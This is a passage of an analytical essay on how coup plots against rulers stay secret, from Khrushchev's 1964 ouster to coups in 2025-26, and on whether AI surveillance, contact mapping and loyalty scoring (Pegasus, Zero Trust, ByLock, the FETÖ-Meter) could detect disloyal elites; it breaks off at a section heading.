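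At least two warnings reached the Khrushchev family. According to RealClearHistory's *The Fall of Nikita Khrushchev* (2011), a woman telephoned Khrushchev's daughter Rada to say that his protégés were planning to overthrow him. Rada didn't believe it, and the one person she told persuaded her not to worry. About a month before the coup, Vasily Galyukov, a former KGB man, contacted Khrushchev's son Sergei after overhearing Nikolai Ignatov, a senior official, on the phone to Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, another member of the Presidium. Galyukov would not go to the KGB because its chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, was one of the plotters. He and Sergei walked in the woods outside Moscow for nearly two hours to avoid being overheard, but Sergei says that the KGB already knew about the meeting from bugged telephones.

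Khrushchev listened to his son Sergei and decided that such different men could not be working together. The next day he repeated the accusation to Podgorny, who laughed it off. He also asked Mikoyan to question Galyukov. After questioning him, Mikoyan made Sergei add a statement of complete confidence in Brezhnev and Podgorny to his notes, then hid the notes under a pile of clothes in a wardrobe. Sergei thinks his father was exhausted and could not bear to doubt friends of several decades.

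On 12 October the Presidium members in Moscow agreed to summon the Central Committee without telling Khrushchev. They had learned from 1957, when he defeated an earlier attempt to remove him by calling the committee together himself. They also withdrew one of his memoranda on agriculture and described it as confused. As Mlechin points out, none of them could claim after that that the discussion had been harmless, so each had more reason to trust the others to go through with removing him.

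The plotters were still frightened. Someone had to telephone Khrushchev at his holiday home on the Black Sea and persuade him to return. Podgorny refused because he had just reported to Khrushchev, and raising a new problem so soon would look suspicious. In Mlechin's account, Brezhnev made the call, pale and with a trembling voice, but Sergei remembers the party secretary Mikhail Suslov making it.

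Semichastny, the KGB chairman, met Khrushchev's plane, replaced his bodyguards and cut off his communications so that he could not even telephone his wife. The KGB also ran military counter-intelligence, so Semichastny could have its officers report even minor troop movements around Moscow to him. Khrushchev had promoted him and, as Sniegon notes in *Making Sense of the Soviet Communist Dictatorship and the Cold War*, a KGB chairman answered only to the party leader. This formally gave Khrushchev sole control of the secret police, but it also meant nobody else was checking what its chairman did.

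After a day of accusations Khrushchev gave in, and on 14 October the Central Committee removed him unanimously. Someone suggested expelling him from the committee as well, but that required a secret ballot. The organisers dropped the idea because they could not be sure of a unanimous result. Some members who had supported his removal in front of their colleagues might have voted differently in private.

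Torigian (2022) uses newly available archives in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* to argue that Khrushchev's ouster was far from inevitable. Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures, and the plotters thought they were running a great risk. Much of the detail comes from memoirs and late interviews, including many hours with Semichastny, who had reason to claim that he kept his nerve. But the accounts agree that Khrushchev heard the names of the main plotters weeks in advance and did very little.

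### Turkey, July 2016

The next two leaders came to power in elections and were not dictators, but plotters in their armed forces faced the same difficulty. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish army helicopter pilot went to the Ankara headquarters of the national intelligence agency, MIT, and reported that other officers had told him to join a raid that night to seize its chief, Hakan Fidan.

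Fidan alerted the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, who grounded military aircraft and ordered armoured vehicles to stay in their barracks. Neither told President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Early that evening Fidan rang the head of Erdoğan's bodyguard and asked whether he could resist an attack, without explaining why. Erdoğan has said he first heard of the trouble from his brother-in-law.

The plotters had planned to start at three in the morning. When they realised that the army command had been alerted, they started the evening before, while the streets were full and people were watching television. The general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers had taken part, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. Far fewer can have known the plan. Prosecutors described meetings of a small group of officers and civilians in an Ankara villa earlier that month, and many conscripts and cadets said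 their commanders had told them they were going on an exercise.

Once the coup had begun, several dozen of its officers used a WhatsApp group to report which roads they had blocked, ask for reinforcements and pass on orders to fire at crowds. Their units were scattered across Istanbul and elsewhere, and they had no single commander whom all of them would obey. The messages reached the public within days and later served as evidence in court. Turkish prosecutors also relied heavily on another messaging app, ByLock, but the warning on 15 July came from a man who informed on the plot.

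The plotters followed Singh's advice about broadcasting by occupying the state television station and making a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken control. But they had not captured Erdoğan, who appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and the general commanding the First Army in Istanbul publicly rejected it. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer decide a coup's outcome in a country with many channels and social media, and that Singh was wrong to think street protests make little difference. The failure still fits Singh's main idea, because undecided officers could see that most of the army had not joined.

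MIT and the police opposed the coup, and the plotters attacked the headquarters of both from the air. Their resistance helped defeat the plotters, as did the First Army and the crowds. The pilot's warning probably mattered as much as any of these, even though it never reached the president, because it deprived the plotters of surprise and made them start at least five hours early, while most people were still awake.

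### Niger, July 2023

General Abdourahamane Tchiani took command of Niger's presidential guard in 2011. In March 2021 the guard stopped a coup attempt two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president, and Bazoum kept Tchiani in his post. Early on 26 July 2023, Tchiani's men confined Bazoum to his residence.

No public account establishes how many people knew beforehand. The first step needed only Tchiani and a few trusted subordinates, since the soldiers were already at the residence and just had to stop the president from leaving. A commander can also speak to his officers every day without making anyone suspicious, so the plotters had little need to write anything down. Several news organisations reported that Bazoum had been about to replace Tchiani. This suggests he had some doubts about the general, but it is not evidence that anyone had warned him of a plot.

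For most of that day the outcome was uncertain. Bazoum's office announced that the army and the national guard were ready to attack the presidential guard if it did not back down. That night ten officers from different branches of the security forces appeared together on state television and said they had removed him. Viewers could see from the mix of uniforms that the coup was no longer the work of one unit. The next day the army's chief of staff accepted the coup, saying he wanted to avoid fighting between the forces and protect the president's life.

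Bazoum could still phone foreign leaders from captivity, but this helped him less than a video call had helped Erdoğan, because his captors could kill him if the army attacked.

### Coups in 2025 and 2026

The soldiers who brought down Madagascar's president in October 2025 coordinated mostly in public. On 11 October, members of CAPSAT, the unit that had helped him to power in 2009, released a video urging other soldiers not to shoot protesters. The next day they announced that they commanded the armed forces. By the time Colonel Michael Randrianirina declared on national radio on 14 October that the army had taken power, most soldiers could already see that it had. Weeks of protest had given each unit a reason to consider changing sides and a way to see whether others did.

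In Guinea-Bissau, officers announced on 26 November 2025 that they had taken power, a day before the presidential election results were due. Their spokesman ran the president's military office, and the president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, told French journalists by telephone that he had been deposed. The former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there observing the election, called it a "ceremonial coup". Embaló's opponents suspect that he arranged it to stop the count, in which case the plotters did not need to hide from him.

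The attempt in Benin on 7 December 2025 failed much as the Turkish one did. Soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked President Patrice Talon's residence before dawn and announced on state television that they had removed him. But they had not captured Talon, his guard held out, and Nigeria sent aircraft and troops to help him. The soldiers who fought Niger's junta in August 2026 were young and, like Tigri's men, could not order the rest of the army to follow them.

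### Do plots need only a few people?

Fifteen people were enough to arrest Beria, and perhaps fewer began the coup in Niger. But dozens of people helped remove Khrushchev, and thousands of soldiers took part in the Turkish coup attempt. A plot can stay small if its members already control the guards around the leader or can get armed men into the room with him. Otherwise they have to recruit more widely.

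A plot is more likely to leak as more people learn of it. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a leak is 26 per cent with 15 people and 87 per cent with 100. Plotters therefore limit how many know by telling others only part of the plan, as Khrushchev did with Mikoyan and the Turkish officers did with their cadets.

There is better evidence that plotters write little down. In the two Soviet cases they prepared almost entirely by talking, and the Turkish officers seem to have done most of their planning face to face. Ministers and generals have routine reasons to meet, unlike ordinary citizens planning a revolt. In Turkey, written messages became important on the night of the coup attempt, when the plotters were no longer trying to hide.

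### What happens to warnings?

Of the four, only Khrushchev clearly received a good warning and misjudged it. Beria apparently had none, and no specific warning to Bazoum has become public. In Turkey the intelligence chief received the warning and acted on part of it, but did not pass it to the president. The common belief that leaders ignore warnings therefore covers at least two different failures, leaders misjudging warnings and officials not passing them on.

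Khrushchev had some reason to disbelieve the report. It described snatches of conversation, came from a man he didn't know, and accused colleagues he had worked with for years. A leader who acted on every such report would purge many loyal people, as Stalin did. Khrushchev's mistake was to check the story with one of the accused. He also could not have relied on the KGB to investigate, because its chairman was in the plot.

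### Which side does the security service take?

Semichastny's choice to join the 1964 plot against Khrushchev was probably decisive. Had he stayed loyal, he could have reported the plot months earlier, and Khrushchev would have kept his bodyguards and telephones. In Niger, the force protecting the president carried out the coup, so its choice decided whether one happened. The Turkish and Beria cases are less clear. MIT and the police helped Erdoğan, but so did many others. Beria controlled the police but lost because the army reached him before he could give any orders.

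Physical access to the leader seems to matter at least as much. Successful plotters held Beria and Bazoum prisoner and cut Khrushchev off from everyone who might have helped him. The coups against Erdoğan and Talon, who both stayed free, collapsed within a day. A security service is especially dangerous to a leader because it usually controls this access. Whoever ran an automated surveillance system would pose the same problem.

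### The plots that never reach the record

All four plots stayed secret long enough for the plotters to act, but historians and journalists mostly reconstruct plots that got that far, so these cases make secrecy look more reliable than it is. Suppose officers begin 100 plots, informers expose 60, and the other 40 lead to an attempt. Someone who studied only the attempts would conclude that secrecy always held, when it held in 40 of the 100 plots. Plots that their members quietly abandon leave even less evidence than exposed ones.

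The standard lists share this bias. Powell and Thyne count only open attempts, so they leave out conspiracies that the police break up beforehand. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses their data to show that attempts took place in only about 4 per cent of country-years since 1950 and that roughly half succeeded, which it attributes to plotters choosing their moment carefully. Capozza makes the same point: "Coups are launched, not drawn." If surveillance improved, officers might abandon the less promising plots, so there would be fewer attempts but about the same share would succeed. A steady success rate therefore does not show that surveillance has no effect.

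Adding known conspiracies to the list, as the Cline Center does, corrects only part of this bias and creates another, because rulers also invent plots. In October 2025 Nigeria's armed forces announced the arrest of 16 officers for indiscipline and denied reports of a planned coup, so anyone counting plots that December would have had good reason to leave the case out. In January 2026 the armed forces said that some of the officers would stand trial for plotting to overthrow the government.

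## What can AI learn about who is loyal?

The men who removed Khrushchev planned it in person and through hints, so a complete record of their telephone calls might have shown little more than complaints about his manners. To catch them, an AI system would have needed access to their conversations and a record of whom they met, and it would have had to infer from these whether they meant to remove him. As of 2026, software can read messages well and cheaply, and it can map people's contacts if a ruler has the records. No public evidence shows that any system can reliably predict which minister or general will turn against a ruler.

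### Reading communications

A ruler can collect his ministers' communications by ordering a telephone company to copy calls, putting microphones in a flat, or infecting a phone with spyware, which copies messages on the device itself, where encryption doesn't protect them. Software turns speech into text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can translate the text, summarise it and find passages that match a written description, such as "complaints about the president" or "plans to meet without aides". An older keyword filter would find the word "coup" but miss a general's remark that the old man ought to rest. A language model has a fair chance of flagging it, especially if it also has the general's earlier messages.

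Suppose that 400 senior people each speak, send and receive a total of 15,000 words a day, or 6 million words between them. A person reading 250 words a minute can read 120,000 in an eight-hour day, so the ruler would need 50 full-time readers. A language model that cost a dollar per million words could do the first reading for six dollars a day. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and policing systems in countries from the United States to China, and likewise describes AI's contribution to state surveillance as a dramatic fall in cost and labour. But a language model would not help the ruler plant microphones in these people's flats.

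The best-documented tool for getting the messages is Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then copy messages and call logs and switch on the microphone and camera. In 2021 journalists obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients seem to have selected for possible hacking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the people the journalists identified from it included several Arab royals and more than 600 politicians and officials, among them cabinet ministers and military and security officers.

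Foreign governments seem to have selected most of the presidents and prime ministers on the list. But *World Leaders on Pegasus List Include France's President Macron* (2021), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, found signs that Kazakhstan and Morocco selected members of their own elites. In 2017 and 2018, while Nursultan Nazarbayev ruled Kazakhstan, the list included his prime minister, the first deputy prime minister, and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who was next in line for the presidency. Moroccan agents appear to have selected their own prime minister and even King Mohammed VI, so a security service may watch the ruler as well as his allies. A number's presence on the list doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone, and reporters could not examine the leaders' devices. NSO denies that the list shows its customers' targets and says no customer ever targeted the king.

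OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* (2026) reports a former officer's account of how his service used Pegasus. Intelligence chiefs approved a target phone, and officers passed on its identifying number so that it could be infected. If they knew the owner was meeting a judge at a certain time, they could have the phone record the conversation, and they then downloaded the recording. Morocco has always denied using Pegasus. The officer's account doesn't involve AI, but it shows that talking face to face is no protection if somebody brings an infected phone. A language model would take over the slow work of listening to the recordings.

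A more recent case comes from Russia, though it also involves no mention of AI. In May 2026 the Russian investigative outlet Important Stories published what it described as a report by an EU country's intelligence service. According to the outlet's *Vladimir Putin fears an assassination attempt and a coup* (2026), the Kremlin has installed surveillance systems in the homes of Putin's cooks, bodyguards and photographers, and the report associates the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu with the risk of a coup. A serving officer of the FSB, the domestic security service, told the outlet that his unit now struggled to get wiretaps for ordinary criminal cases because the equipment had been diverted to monitoring the government. CNN obtained the same report, so Paton Walsh's *Unsettled Kremlin tightens security around Putin amid assassinations and coup fears* does not independently confirm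 its claims.

According to the same report, people who work near Putin are allowed to carry only phones without internet access. This presumably makes it harder for Ukraine or anyone else to track him. It also leaves his own security services with far less data from those phones to analyse.

The closest reported case of AI reading officials' messages for signs of disloyalty comes from a democracy and concerns ordinary civil servants. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm that the software was in use. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team,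 but did not directly address whether it was monitoring staff. The privacy group EPIC opened an investigation into this allegation and a similar one at the Department of Veterans Affairs (EPIC 2025). One manager had already warned staff to be careful about what they said and typed, and a warning like that changes what people write even if the software doesn't exist.

A ruler who could read everything his allies wrote would still miss what they said on a walk without their phones. Khrushchev's son and his informant talked this way in the woods outside Moscow, long before mobile phones. The ruler would also miss a note carried by a driver. Two old friends can agree in person to use "the fishing trip" as code, and if they really do go fishing, reading their messages won't reveal it. Even an accurate transcript can leave open whether the speaker is loyal, as a transcript of one of Brezhnev's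 complaints about Khrushchev would have done.

### Mapping contacts and movements

A system can map people's contacts without recording what they say, using data from phone companies, number-plate cameras, door passes, flight bookings and banks. It treats each person as a point and draws a line between two people when they call each other, travel together, exchange money or have their phones in the same building. Over time it learns what is normal for each person. If the interior minister calls the police chief every day, another call is routine, but three late visits to a tank commander might be significant.

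Statistical software could draw such maps long before language models existed. Language models have made the records easier to prepare, for example by matching different spellings of a name or finding a company's owners in a scanned contract. But somebody still has to order the ministries and banks to hand over their files. Sania and colleagues found that merging administrative data and using it for policing and political punishment was one of the main features that made such systems useful for authoritarian purposes.

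China has tried AI surveillance on its own officials. In 2019, the South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* described a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built with the Communist Party's internal control bodies, and that its researchers called Zero Trust. The system could search more than 150 government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. It looked for signs of corruption such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car in a family member's name, or a family member's bid for a government contract. It estimated the chance that the official was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. It could also check satellite images to see whether a road had been built in a village that had received money for one.

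The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. One researcher who helped to build it said it was right in most cases but bad at explaining its conclusions, so a person had to work closely with it. The researchers did not say how many honest officials it had flagged.

Officials disliked Zero Trust. One disciplinary officer in Jiangxi province said nobody had been willing to supply the data, though officials usually gave in under pressure. Others asked what law allowed a computer to access protected databases. At least three local governments in Hunan switched the system off, and the researchers saw little hope of extending it to the whole country. They had chosen 30 mostly poor and remote counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the total, partly to avoid provoking more powerful officials. Zero Trust therefore shows that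 AI can find suspicious patterns in officials' records, but nobody tested it on officials with enough power to seriously resist it.

The party has since returned to the idea with Xi's support. In January 2025, an anti-corruption body in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state-owned assets, after an AI system flagged irregularities in public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Investigators found that bidders had bribed him to pay off the people who judged the bids. The story comes from a documentary on state television, which had a strong incentive to choose a successful case. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam 2025) also describes the use of newer tools such as the Chinese language model DeepSeek. In January 2026, the party's top anti-corruption body promised to use more big data and AI, China Daily reported.

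All these systems look for corruption, not disloyalty. But a corruption case can be enough to bring down a general, as in Xi's purge.

A map of contacts works least well on people whose jobs require them to meet. In June 1953 it might have picked up Khrushchev's dealings with the air-defence commander, but his visits to other members of the Presidium would not have stood out, because he saw them all the time. In Niger, Tchiani and his guards could have plotted without adding a new contact to the map. Plotters who know about the system can also send a cousin or a driver in their place. If they leave their phones at home, two phones going unused on the same evening may give them away, unless that happens every weekend.

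### How ByLock put innocent people on a list

Turkey's use of data from the messaging app ByLock shows that an accurate record can still lead to the wrong people. The government blamed the attempted coup of July 2016 on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, and said his movement had created ByLock to communicate in secret. Turkish intelligence had gained access to the app's server, which held 215,000 usernames. According to Boston Review, about 40,000 of these users were easy to identify from their names or messages. To find the others, investigators searched the country's internet traffic logs and listed about 102,000 phone numbers that had connected to the server.

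Mustafa Yaman, a lawyer in Istanbul who had opposed Gülen for decades, spent almost six months in detention because his phone had contacted ByLock's server 178 times. Prosecutors wanted a 15-year sentence, although they had no messages from him. He had probably used an app that calculated prayer times. Tuncay Beşikçi, a forensic expert who had often worked for Turkish prosecutors, found that this app, a music player and several others contained a line of code that silently connected to the server. He thinks Gülen's followers wrote the apps to hide ByLock's real users among thousands of innocent people.

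In December 2017 prosecutors agreed to review the cases of 11,480 people whom such apps had redirected without their knowledge, according to Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017). If all of them were on the list of 102,000 numbers, at least 11 per cent of the list was wrong. Beşikçi was trying to clear about 20,000 more people, which would raise the figure to around 31 per cent. He learned that a prosecutor in Ankara had discovered the problem more than a year earlier but had been too frightened to tell anyone, because in many cases ByLock was the only evidence.

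Even real users had not necessarily joined a plot. The Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Report on the Legal and Technical Issues Around Turkey’s Malicious Bylock Prosecutions* (2021), by a group that campaigns against these prosecutions, points out that the app had shut down in March 2016, four months before the coup attempt. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the judges found that Turkish courts had convicted a man of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation mainly because he had used ByLock, without establishing what he himself had intended. By June 2026 the court had found violations for 3,554 applicants in this line of cases, according to a lawyer cited in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases*. (Turkish exiles run the centre.)

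The ByLock investigation didn't use AI. The phones had connected to the server, but the mistake was to infer use of the app from a connection, membership from use, and treason from membership. AI might not have prevented this, because a model trained on the same list would have learned to classify people with the prayer app as dangerous.

### Predicting disloyalty

Loyalty prediction turns facts about a person into a score. Designers can choose the facts and their weights, or a machine-learning system can derive them from past cases of loyal and disloyal people. Either way, someone then decides what score is high enough to act on.

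The largest known attempt to score a military elite used an Excel spreadsheet, not machine learning or a language model. Cihat Yaycı, a Turkish rear admiral, designed the spreadsheet, called the FETÖ-Meter (FETÖ is the government's name for Gülen's movement). *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) reports that it profiled at least 810,000 people. The unit that ran it collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking records and the call and internet records of about a million phone numbers. Daily Sabah (2018), a pro-government newspaper, presented it as a success that had helped the army find infiltrators, and reported that it was used to examine 810,000 serving and retired officers and relatives.

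Officers with fewer than one point were to be monitored, and those with one to two points investigated. Two points could bring suspension or dismissal, and three points meant dismissal. Using ByLock alone added four points, and a relative's use of it added up to two. Some of the other criteria have no obvious connection to a coup. An officer got 0.05 points for marrying after a very short engagement, and up to 0.05 for each foreign-language course.

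The system also gave points for doing well, apparently because Yaycı believed that Gülen's followers had helped one another into good posts. Suppose an officer entered military school between 2003 and 2013, graduated with high marks, received excellent evaluations and an early promotion, took the general staff course and served at NATO. If the points add up, his total under the published ranges would be between 0.71 and 2.4. He would only be under observation at 0.71 but could lose his job at 2.4, without any evidence that he ever met a follower of Gülen, so whoever chose his points within each range had a lot of power over his career.

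Turkut and Yıldız attribute all of the more than 20,000 military dismissals to the FETÖ-Meter. They probably overstate its role, because the government dismissed well over a thousand soldiers in July 2016, before the unit started work that September. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with ten dismissed officers, all of whom deny any link to Gülen. But five of the ten had received promotions or important posts after the coup attempt, so their commanders evidently had not considered them a threat. No one has independently checked how many people the system classified correctly.

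In the summer of 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute in eastern China, posted a video about a device that used AI to combine facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity. News reports described it as a loyalty test for Communist Party members. Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty* reported that the institute had encouraged 43 party members on the research team to take party lessons while the software monitored them.

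Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* reports that the institute itself described the device more modestly. It claimed that the device could measure how well people concentrated on, accepted and mastered political teaching, so that organisers could improve their lessons. It also hoped to strengthen members' determination to follow the party. The institute's post soon disappeared, and nobody outside the institute has been able to test the claims. Even if the device worked perfectly, it would measure attention, and someone planning to remove the general secretary would also have good reason to listen carefully to his speeches.

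Loyalty also changes with circumstances. In July 2021 OCCRP described Tokayev, by then Kazakhstan's president, as still staunchly loyal to Nazarbayev, who had kept control of the Security Council. Six months later, during violent unrest, Tokayev took over the council and began removing Nazarbayev's relatives and allies from power. If somebody did listen to his phone in 2017 and 2018, they may have found no sign of disloyalty because he had not yet decided to turn against Nazarbayev.

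### Does the calibration dilemma apply to an elite?

Any system that scores people for disloyalty needs a cut-off for treating someone as a threat, and any cut-off produces mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low cut-off catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. These false positives waste investigators' time, create grievances and teach people that obedience doesn't keep them safe. A high cut-off misses more real threats, and the ruler may feel secure when he isn't. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of data or computing power can remove this trade-off.

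They think regimes respond by swinging between strict and loose control, which they call threshold whiplash. Their main example is China's health code, which used colours to decide who could travel during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mistaken red codes and other arbitrary restrictions made people angry, and after protests in several cities in November 2022, the government suddenly abandoned most controls. The example is only partly convincing because the economy was also suffering, so the government might have lifted its restrictions even if every code had been correct.

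Even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people when real threats are rare. If ten people in a population of a million are threats, a system that is right about 99 per cent of people will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat, and no police force can carefully investigate them all.

A ruling elite is far smaller, and the ruler already knows who belongs to it. Suppose it has 400 members, 8 of whom are plotting. A system that flags 90 per cent of plotters and 5 per cent of loyal people would flag about 7 plotters and 20 loyal people. The table shows what happens if the ruler changes the cut-off for flagging someone, also using hypothetical error rates.

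| Cut-off | Plotters flagged, out of 8 | Loyal people flagged, out of 392 | Share of the list who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 1%) | 4 | 4 | about half |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 7 | 20 | 27% |
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 20%) | 8 | 78 | 9% |

The ruler still has to choose between missing plotters and suspecting loyal people. But even the longest list has only 86 names, and a security service could follow that many people for a month. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is more useful when the state already knows whom it is interested in, so they did not intend their argument about rare threats to cover a group like this.

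Checking by hand improves the list only if the check adds new information. Suppose investigators look into all 27 people on the middle list, and identify 80 per cent of the plotters and clear 90 per cent of the others. Their new list would have about 6 plotters and 2 loyal people. If they only reread the records that produced the alert, they would probably repeat its mistakes. Stalin's police obtained confessions from the innocent as well as the guilty, so he could not use confessions to tell them apart. In Turkey the prosecutor who did find the error kept quiet. Sania and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the systems they studied, where officials often did not carry out the human checks meant to catch mistakes.

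The calculation also assumes that a plot exists, and usually there isn't one. If the chance of a plot at any given moment is one in ten, a person on the middle list has only about a 3.5 per cent chance of being a plotter, instead of 27 per cent. The length of the list would not help much in telling whether there is a plot, since it would have about 27 names with a plot and 20 without one, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven. If the system made fresh mistakes every month, it would flag 46 per cent of the loyal members at least once in a year. In practice it would more likely flag the same people repeatedly, because they travel a lot or have relatives who attract suspicion.

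Missed plotters may matter less than the table suggests, because a ruler who catches one member of a plot can often find the others through him. If the system had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each plotter, it would almost never miss all eight. But people in the same plot take the same precautions, so a system that misses one is more likely to miss the others. A system that catches 90 per cent of plotters on average might catch everyone in nine plots and no one in the tenth, which would probably be the best organised.

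False positives are fewer in an elite, but each one wrongly flags someone powerful. The 20 loyal people might include the commander of the capital's garrison and the deputy head of intelligence. Someone wrongly given a red code can complain or join a protest, but a garrison commander has troops, and friends who may tell him that he is under investigation. If the ruler acts on the alert, he loses a loyal supporter. If he only investigates and the commander finds out, the commander may consider a coup for the first time.

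### Why are the training data so poor?

A machine-learning system that predicts disloyalty needs examples of people who turned against a leader and people who did not. The Cline Center's worldwide list of coups and conspiracies has only 1,161 entries. Any one country has a few dozen at most, usually far fewer, and many of them happened before anyone in the country had a mobile phone. The Turkish officers sent their WhatsApp messages during the coup attempt, so a system trained on them would be good at recognising a coup under way rather than predicting one.

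A ruler could instead train the system on his past purges, which provide many examples. It would then learn to identify the kind of people he had purged, whether or not they had been disloyal. Trained on the files of Stalin's police, it would have flagged officers who had served abroad or been named by arrested colleagues, and it would have classified Tukhachevsky as disloyal, as Stalin did.

Language models partly avoid the shortage, because they can follow a written description of suspicious behaviour without any labelled examples. But nobody can measure how often such a system is wrong without a reasonable number of known plotters to test it on. So a real ruler would not have figures like the 90 per cent and 5 per cent in the example above. The company or institute selling him the system would probably offer some, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such vendors to exaggerate.

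People also hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for stating a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. Voroshilov's loud praise of Beria and the shouts of loyalty at Saddam's meeting in 1979 may both have been examples. The more dangerous it is to seem disloyal, the more alike loyal and disloyal people look, and the less a system can learn from what they say in public.

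The best argument that AI monitoring could succeed where older loyalty tests failed is that private messages should be more honest, but this holds only while people believe that nobody is reading them. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that rulers gain a good deal from advertising their surveillance, because people who think they are being watched censor themselves. A ruler can't fully get both deterrence and honest messages, because monitoring deters his ministers only if they know about it, and then they write less candidly.

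Once people discover which signals a system uses, they stop producing them. This is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Citizens learn by trial and error to use coded language or leave their phones at home. Members of an elite may learn faster, since some of them approved the system's budget or know the people who run it. In Turkey, a book on public sale in 2018 contained the FETÖ-Meter's table of points.

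A general can be careful once he knows he is being watched, but he can't change the record of whom he called in 2023. A new system can search years of stored calls and payments that seemed harmless at the time. A ruler therefore probably learns the most soon after he introduces a system, when it uncovers friendships and debts his allies never thought to hide. From these he may learn who could plot together, but not whether they want to.

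*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how much China still relies on local officials, neighbourhood committees and other human intermediaries, despite its cameras and software. In an elite, drivers, secretaries and bodyguards could play a similar part, because they hear what people say after putting their phones away. But they can also invent reports, which look much the same in a database as true ones.

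Officials can also use the system against one another. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Somebody who wanted to ruin a rival general could similarly add a payment to the general's bank records or arrange for his phone to contact a suspicious server. Carrozza and colleagues note that generative AI has made deception much easier, and a recording of a general discussing a coup can now be faked with little effort.

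In 2012, before ByLock, a Turkish court convicted more than 300 officers in the Sledgehammer case, largely because of digital files, supposedly from 2003, that described a coup plan. Some of the files contained traces of software that Microsoft released in 2007. A court acquitted the defendants in a 2015 retrial, and prosecutors came to suspect Gülen's followers of fabricating evidence against rival officers. According to Turkut and Yıldız, Yaycı staffed the FETÖ-Meter unit partly with officers who had been defendants in Sledgehammer and a similar case. One man who worked in the unit for three months said that its data came from lists these officers had drawn up before the coup attempt, and that some of the people on the lists were already dead.

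## Would complete monitoring end the threat of removal?

Suppose a ruler had a far better system than the FETÖ-Meter, one that covered nearly everything his ministers and generals wrote, said and did. Whether he could then stop sharing power depends on how far the system lowers φ, the chance that a rebellion succeeds after he cheats his allies. Boix and Svolik do not discuss AI. The calculations below put invented numbers into their formulas, and in places extend the formulas, so they are illustrations rather than Boix and Svolik's results.

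### How far can punishment go?

In the baseline example, the ruler holds 0.2 of the country's power (λ), needs 0.8 to govern (κ0) and promises his allies 70 per cent of the benefits of rule. If he cheats, a rebellion against him succeeds half the time. With a patience (δ) of 0.9, he keeps his word, because doing so requires a patience of only 0.67 without a council and 0.63 with one.

Surveillance could raise r, the punishment that a failed rebel expects. If the penalty is 10 and the ruler identifies one rebel in ten, the expected punishment is 1. If software that analyses calls and movements lets him identify nine in ten, it rises to 9. An increase this large is more realistic for an officer who passed on a message or ignored the plot than for a general who sent tanks into the capital, whom the ruler could identify without AI.

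When r rises from 1 to 9, φ falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The ruler now needs a patience of at least 0.92 to keep his bargain without a council and 0.88 with one, so a ruler with a patience of 0.9 keeps it only if he has a council. If his own power also rises to 0.7, perhaps because he has bought automated forces that don't need a general to command them, φ falls to 0.21. The patience he needs with a council then rises to 0.91, so at 0.9 the bargain fails even with one.

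Punishment alone can't push φ below 1 − κ0, which is 0.2 here, because in one period out of five the regime is so weak that it would fall even if every ally stood by the ruler. An ally who realises this doesn't fear punishment, since the ruler won't be there to punish him. But as the ruler's own power, λ, approaches κ0, he needs fewer allies. Once it reaches κ0, he needs none, so he has nobody to bargain with.

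The failure at 0.91 is less dramatic than it sounds. It means that the ruler can't credibly promise his allies 70 per cent, but he could still credibly promise them 68 per cent. With a council, the largest share he can credibly promise is

φ(1 − δ + δp) / (1 − δ + δφp)

where p is the probability of good times, 0.8 in the example. This share is 89 per cent in the baseline, 74 per cent with the harsher punishment, and just under 69 per cent when the ruler's own power grows as well. In this model, a weaker threat of removal shrinks the allies' share by degrees, and it reaches zero only when the threat does.

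### Catching a plot before it starts

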